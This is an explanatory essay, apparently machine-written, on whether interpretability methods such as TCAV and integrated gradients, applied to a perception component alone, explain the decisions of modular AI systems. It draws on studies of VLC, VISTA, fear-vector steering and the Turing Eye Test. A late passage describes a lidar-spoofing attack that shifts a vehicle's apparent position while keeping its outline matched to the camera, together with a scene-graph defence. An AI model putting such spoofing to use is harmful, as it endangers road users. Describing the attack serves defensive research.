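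A system can also carry information from one frame to the next without acting on the world. In the Tempe crash, the system erased the tracking history each time it changed the pedestrian's class, so the effect of one label depended on the labels before it. The planner then receives a sequence of perception outputs, and the chain rule has a term for each earlier frame. If the car's actions also affect those frames, the engineer needs the derivatives of the car's motion and of the street around it. Few engineers have these, so the practical alternative is to change the perception component's output in a simulator and record what the car does.

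## What do experiments on modular systems show?

The experiments below changed or replaced one part of a modular system and recorded the final answer. They test modularity, not TCAV or IG, but they provide indirect evidence on whether the two methods still work in isolation, because they show how much an engineer can learn about the system's decisions from a finding about the perception component. None of them ran a direct test, which would apply TCAV and IG to the same perception component twice, once to explain its own output and once to explain the decision of the system around it, and then check whether both results support the same conclusions.

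### One perception component in two systems

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) introduces a system called VLC, in which a vision-language model names what is in a picture and a logical circuit applies a fixed rule to the names. The three tasks are to add two handwritten numbers, to decide whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and to decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

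They compared VLC with Prism, an older design in which a language model applies the rule instead of a circuit. Both systems used the same vision-language model with the same prompting strategy, so they had nearly the same perception component. The table gives percentages for the largest pictures, with the concept accuracy measured in VLC:

| Task | Concept accuracy | Right answers, language model (Prism) | Right answers, circuit (VLC) |
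|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 52.1 | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| Odd number of ones | 48.8 | 50.5 | 60.3 |
| Same shape, same colour | 62.4 | 56.4 | 92.2 |

On the shapes, one system was right 56 per cent of the time and the other 92 per cent. Applying TCAV or IG to the vision-language model's answers would give the same results for both systems, so neither method could explain the difference.

The last row also shows that a system can be right more often than its perception component. For addition, VLC's two accuracies are identical, which suggests that a picture counts towards concept accuracy only if every name is right. If the same holds for the shapes, VLC got at least one name wrong but still reached the right answer in about 30 per cent of the pictures.

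The rule explains how this can happen. If a picture contains a red square and a blue square, the answer is "false" whatever colour the model reports for a lone circle. When the system counts ones, misreading a single digit always reverses the answer, although a second mistake would reverse it back. The circuit has no slope, but an engineer can test whether a name matters by changing it and rerunning the circuit. For example, IG might show that the model called the circle green because of the background, and rerunning the circuit with the correct colour would then show whether that mistake affected the answer.

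The same kind of repair therefore also improves answers more in some systems than in others. When Chen and colleagues trained the vision-language model to name objects better, concept accuracy on the largest shape pictures rose from 62.4 to 85.8 per cent, but the share of right answers rose only from 92.2 to 97.4 per cent. For the ones and zeros, concept accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 48.8 to 74.9 per cent, and the share of right answers rose from 60.3 to 83.8 per cent.

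Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, claims that engineers can inspect each module's output independently and that a failure in one module does not destabilise the whole. VLC supports the first claim, since engineers can read the names it produces. The second is doubtful for a chain of modules. Chen and colleagues also tested ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a program that calls other models. It did well on the shapes but answered only 0.04 per cent of the largest addition pictures correctly. They found no fault in the programs and attribute the errors to the models the programs called, such as an object detector that failed to find the digits accurately.

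### Right decisions from wrong symbols

VLC's vision-language model already knew what "red" and "square" mean. Some systems have to learn their symbols from the final answer alone, and they can learn the wrong ones. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut and describe an example from earlier research. A car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both lead to the same action, its network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights. Ordinary driving doesn't reveal the mistake, but an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, would drive on:

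| Situation | Network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | nothing | drives on | drives on |
| Red light | red light | stops | drives on |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops | drives on (wrong) |
| Both | red light | stops | drives on (wrong) |

The final answer only weakly constrains the symbols. Assume the network gives the same output for every frame of a given situation. In each of the three situations that require stopping, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and an ordinary car will stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to make every decision correctly, only one of which has the intended meanings. Training on emergency vehicles as well would force the "pedestrian" output to always be right. The "red light" output could still be anything when a pedestrian is present, which leaves four ways.

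Explaining the perception component in isolation is an advantage here, because it could reveal this shortcut. For a frame with a pedestrian and a green light, IG should attribute the "red light" output mostly to the pedestrian. TCAV should give "pedestrian" a high score for the same output. An explanation of the car's decision to stop would also highlight the pedestrian, but that would look correct, so the fault would stay hidden.

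The engineer still needs the rules of the wider system to know what each output is supposed to mean. A simpler test is to compare the network's reports with the truth for a few frames. In another example from Marra and colleagues, a network reads three pictures of digits, and training requires only that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by reading every picture as 0. Because its output never changes, IG would give every pixel zero and TCAV would give every concept zero, but anyone who looked at the outputs would already have noticed the problem.

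Concept bottleneck models prevent most such mistakes by training the symbols directly. They predict named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and then compute the label from those predictions alone. Since the training data include the right concepts, the network is penalised for calling a pedestrian a red light. A user can also correct a concept and see how the label changes. According to Marra and colleagues, the drawbacks are that someone has to choose a suitable vocabulary and usually label the concepts in the training data. Newer versions take the concepts from pretrained models, which saves labelling but can carry over those models' errors.

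Concept labels don't determine which evidence the network uses. A "pedestrian" output could match nearly every label and still rely on crosswalks. The bottleneck lets an engineer trace the car's decision back to "pedestrian" but no further. Marra and colleagues likewise point out that symbolic explanations in general are faithful to the symbolic steps but don't explain how the network produced its symbols.

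TCAV and IG are well suited to that missing part. Each concept has its own score with a gradient, and the score's effect on the output can be traced through the rest of the model. If the label is a weighted sum of the concept scores, the attributions for the concepts combine exactly, as described earlier. But if engineers train both parts together, the scores may encode information beyond the concepts they are named for. For example, the difference between a "pedestrian" score of 0.91 and one of 0.93 could encode the presence of a crosswalk, and the second part could learn to use that difference.

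### A sensor that answers short questions

The interface can also be a conversation. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called VISTA, in which a language model, the reasoner, has to answer a question about a picture it can't see. The reasoner sends short queries to a vision-language model, the sensor, which receives only the picture and the current query. The sensor is instructed to answer simple factual queries, such as "How many cups are on the table?", and to reject any that need interpretation.

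In one example, the question was whether some men were assembling parts of a building. A vision-language model working alone answered "yes" because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's reasoner asked what the men were doing and correctly answered "no".

On SpuriVerse, a set of questions with misleading cues, VISTA scored 53.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the sensor. Ye and colleagues report a gain of 16.3 percentage points over the same vision-language model on its own. That comparison favours VISTA, because the lone model had to answer immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 47.4, which reduces the gain to 6.4 points. VISTA also has a second model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 641 questions, but training the lone vision-language model on the same questions lowered its score from 47.4 to 44.5.

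The VISTA paper attributes the system's robustness to its narrow interface. When the sensor could answer every query, the SpuriVerse score fell from 53.8 to 51.4. The score on everyday questions without misleading cues rose from 76.4 to 77.3, but a difference that small could be chance in a set of 882 questions.

They also support the narrow interface with a theorem. It limits the average gap between the reasoner's error in training and in general to

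√(2T log k)

where T is the number of queries and k is the number of possible replies, including a rejection. The errors range from 0 to 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. But even with one query and two possible replies, the limit is √(2 log 2), or about 1.18. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the experimental evidence.

Training the reasoner also changed the sensor's workload, which matters more to someone explaining the sensor in isolation. Before the training, a SpuriVerse question took 3.4 rounds of conversation on average, and the sensor rejected 18 per cent of the queries. Afterwards, a question took 7.3 rounds and the sensor rejected 32 per cent, although its weights had not changed. An engineer who had used IG to explain the sensor's answers before the training would have correct explanations of answers that the trained reasoner might never request. With a sensor like this, it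 makes sense to collect queries from the running system and explain the answers to those.

The sensor also accounts for only part of the system's errors. People examined 100 wrong answers from three sets of questions and attributed 56 per cent to the sensor, which had either misperceived the picture or rejected a query it should have answered. They attributed 28 per cent to the reasoner and 13 per cent to other causes.

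A sensor error doesn't always produce a wrong answer. For one picture, the sensor repeatedly counted two people because it misclassified sculptures. The reasoner's queries about what was in the picture and how many sculptures there were revealed the contradiction, and it answered correctly. IG might have explained the wrong count, but the count didn't determine the answer.

VISTA does have a clear advantage for explanation, because its record of queries and replies contains all the visual information that the reasoner received. If the record doesn't mention the scaffolding, the reasoner can't have used it. In an audit of 30 SpuriVerse questions, people judged that 77 per cent of VISTA's records did not rely on misleading cues, compared with 43 per cent of the lone model's written reasoning. The sensor might still answer "yes, they are working" because of the scaffolding, and the record wouldn't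 show that, but applying TCAV or IG to the sensor's answer could.

### Steering perception and reasoning separately

VISTA's error analysis relies on people's judgement of where errors arose. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, instead intervened in each stage of a system that classifies buildings by safety after an earthquake. In the perception stage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes photographs of a building and generates a structured report on the damage. In the reasoning stage, the same model takes the report, together with similar past cases and safety rules, and labels the building green, yellow or red (unsafe). Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe, but the system labelled only 10 of these red, with no false alarms.

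People become more cautious when they are afraid, so Zhou tried to steer the model with a vector for fear. The vector was the average activation for frightening photographs minus the average for neutral ones, at three late layers. This is the difference of means that also serves as a simple CAV. The experiment added half of this vector to the activations in one stage or both. The counts below follow from the reported rates:

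| Stage with the fear vector | Unsafe buildings labelled red, out of 37 | Increase | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | | |
| Both | 28 | 18 | 100% |
| Perception only | 27 | 17 | 94.4% |
| Reasoning only | 11 | 1 | 5.6% |

When added in both stages, a random vector of the same length increased the number of buildings labelled unsafe by only 2, and a happiness vector increased it by 1. Subtracting the fear vector left no buildings labelled red. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction, and nearly all of it came through the perception stage.

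A sample of 18 buildings is too small to support such exact percentages. The comparison between the stages is also uneven, because in the perception stage the model writes a report of up to 1,024 tokens and the vector can influence every token, while in the reasoning stage the model only has to score three fixed labels.

Even if steering works mainly through perception, the system's original mistakes may have other sources. When Zhou gave the reasoning stage the correct published reports, the system labelled 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings red. Better perception therefore helped a lot, but the reasoning stage still missed the other 14.

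Zhou uses signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell unsafe buildings from others, d′, from the amount of evidence the system requires before it labels one red, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe buildings labelled red, F is the share of other buildings labelled red, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. A c above zero means the system is biased against using the label. Since z is infinite for a share of zero, the calculation adds half a case to each count and one to each total. For the unsteered system, H is 10.5/38 and F is 0.5/29, which gives a d′ of 1.52 and a c of 1.35.

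With the correct reports, d′ rose to 2.42, but c fell only to 0.91, so much of the reluctance remained. An engineer who studied perception alone would have missed that reluctance. The fear vector reduced c to −0.16, but it also reduced d′ to 1.03. The steered system labelled more unsafe buildings red because it applied the label more freely, including to 10 of the 28 buildings that should not have received it.

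Explaining the damage severity that such a component reports, though an obvious choice, may not explain the system's final labels. Adding the fear vector raised the average total severity in the reports from 5.0 to 6.6 and led to more red labels. Subtracting the vector also raised severity, from 5.3 to 6.6, but the red labels disappeared. Across buildings, the correlation between the change in severity and the change in the final label was only 0.31.

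If an engineer had run TCAV on the log-probability of the word "severe" in the reports, a high score for "fear" would have been correct about that word but a poor guide to the decision. Zhou concludes that steering changes the character of the whole report. For example, it often changed the reported construction type, which the system uses to find similar past cases. When the interface is a page of text rather than a single number, the engineer has to choose which part to explain and may overlook the important one.

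Neurons that matter when a model works on its own test pictures may not matter for the decisions of a larger system. Zhou found 256 neurons that the model needed to recognise frightening photographs. Switching them off reduced its success on these photographs by 13 percentage points and hardly affected its recognition of other emotions. In the building system, switching the same neurons off or doubling their activations changed the number of unsafe buildings labelled red by only one. The study covers one model and one set of buildings, so it does not show how common such differences are.

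### Safety checks between components

Modular systems give engineers places to add safety checks. Marra and colleagues describe shields, which check every proposed action against formal rules and block any that violates them. A shield might prevent a car from ever driving towards a pedestrian. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception, since it can't protect a pedestrian whom the perception component didn't detect. According to Marra and colleagues, researchers still don't know when guarantees for the parts of a system extend to the whole.

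The fear vector experiment has a similar implication. Zhou argues that fixed rules after a learned perception stage protect less than one might expect, because a distorted report also distorts the decision. This is plausible, but a language model interpreted the rules in the experiment, and a fixed program might have reacted differently to the changed reports.

Sometimes every component works as it should and the fault appears only in how they interact. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes an attack on cars that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The attacker shifts the lidar points of a van along the camera's line of sight. This makes the van seem much farther away or closer, but its outline still matches the camera image. Hallyburton and Pajic calculate that an attacker could shift a vehicle's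 apparent position by more than 40 metres while its outline still overlapped the original by over 90 per cent.

An explanation of the lidar detector would probably look correct. Engineers design such detectors to recognise an object wherever it is, so the detector responds to the shifted points as it would to a real van there. IG should attribute the detection to the van's points, and TCAV should find the usual concepts. Neither could show that the van is in the wrong place, because that information isn't in the lidar data.

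Hallyburton and Pajic propose converting each sensor's data into a scene graph, a list of relations such as "the van is in front of the truck". Software would then compare the lists. In a simulated street, the lists from the camera and the manipulated lidar data differed on the van and the truck, which exposed the attack. This feasibility study presents one scene in detail, so it doesn't establish how many attacks the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

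### Does separation discard visual information?

All these designs assume that the interface can carry the information the wider system needs. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute this for vision-language models. They argue that such models turn an image into a representation close to language before any reasoning starts. During training, the vision encoder, which processes the image, learns to preserve what captions mention. Details that are hard to put into words, such as whether two lines cross, can be lost, and later reasoning cannot recover them.

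The core of the argument is simple. If two images need different answers but produce the same message at the interface, the reasoning part has to treat them alike and will get at least one wrong. Gao and colleagues also derive a limit on the error:

error ≤ L × (ε_enc + ε_proj)

Here ε_enc is what the vision encoder loses, ε_proj is what is lost in translation for the language model, and L measures how sensitive the task is to these losses. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that errors must occur. Experiments are needed to test whether different images really produce the same message.

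They therefore built the Turing Eye Test, with 490 images of hidden text, distorted three-dimensional characters, colour-blindness plates and fused Chinese characters. All 15 models scored zero or close to it on the first attempt. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores reveal little about current ones. A more lasting result comes from retraining different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The adapter in the table is the part that translates the encoder's output for the language model, and the numbers are percentages of right first answers:

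| Retrained part | Hidden text | 3D characters | Colour plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Adapter only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| All parts | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Gao and colleagues see this as support for their position, since no improvement on the language side repaired the failure. But the experiment also supports studying perception separately, because it traced the fault to one component. It also weakens the claim that the translation into language is to blame, because a retrained encoder passed on enough information for the model to read most of the images, even with the adapter and the language model unchanged.

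They reply that the retrained encoder seems to have memorised patterns, since the gains did not carry over to images in other styles. That is a serious limitation of the encoder, but it doesn't show that the interface is too narrow. The test also mostly involves identifying characters, which are easy to put into words once a model has recognised them. Tasks such as judging whether two lines cross would test the argument more directly.

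The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gao and colleagues accept that reasoning in text works for captions and for questions about what a picture means, but object to it for geometry, precise counting and similar tasks. Ye and colleagues tested VISTA only on everyday photographs, and left out charts and tables because these are hard to break down into short facts. VISTA's reasoner can also query the picture again when something is unclear, although it only gets words back.

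If an interface drops information, explanations of the component need care. A car's perception network might encode that a pedestrian is looking at a phone but pass the planner only a box and the label "pedestrian". The engineer should therefore apply TCAV to an output that crosses the interface, not to a value that stays inside the network.

The alternative that Gao and colleagues propose would make isolation harder. In their design, the reasoning part repeatedly sends queries to the visual representation, and each query influences what perception extracts next. They write one step as

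aₜ = A(z, Q(sₜ); x), sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ)

The current state of the reasoning, sₜ, produces a query Q. The function A uses the query to retrieve information aₜ from the image x and its representation z, and U updates the state. According to the paper, no existing architecture does all of this. In such a system, the same frame could lead to different perceptual results depending on the query, so the perception component would no longer have a single output to explain. An engineer could still explain the result for one fixed query or apply IG to the final answer.
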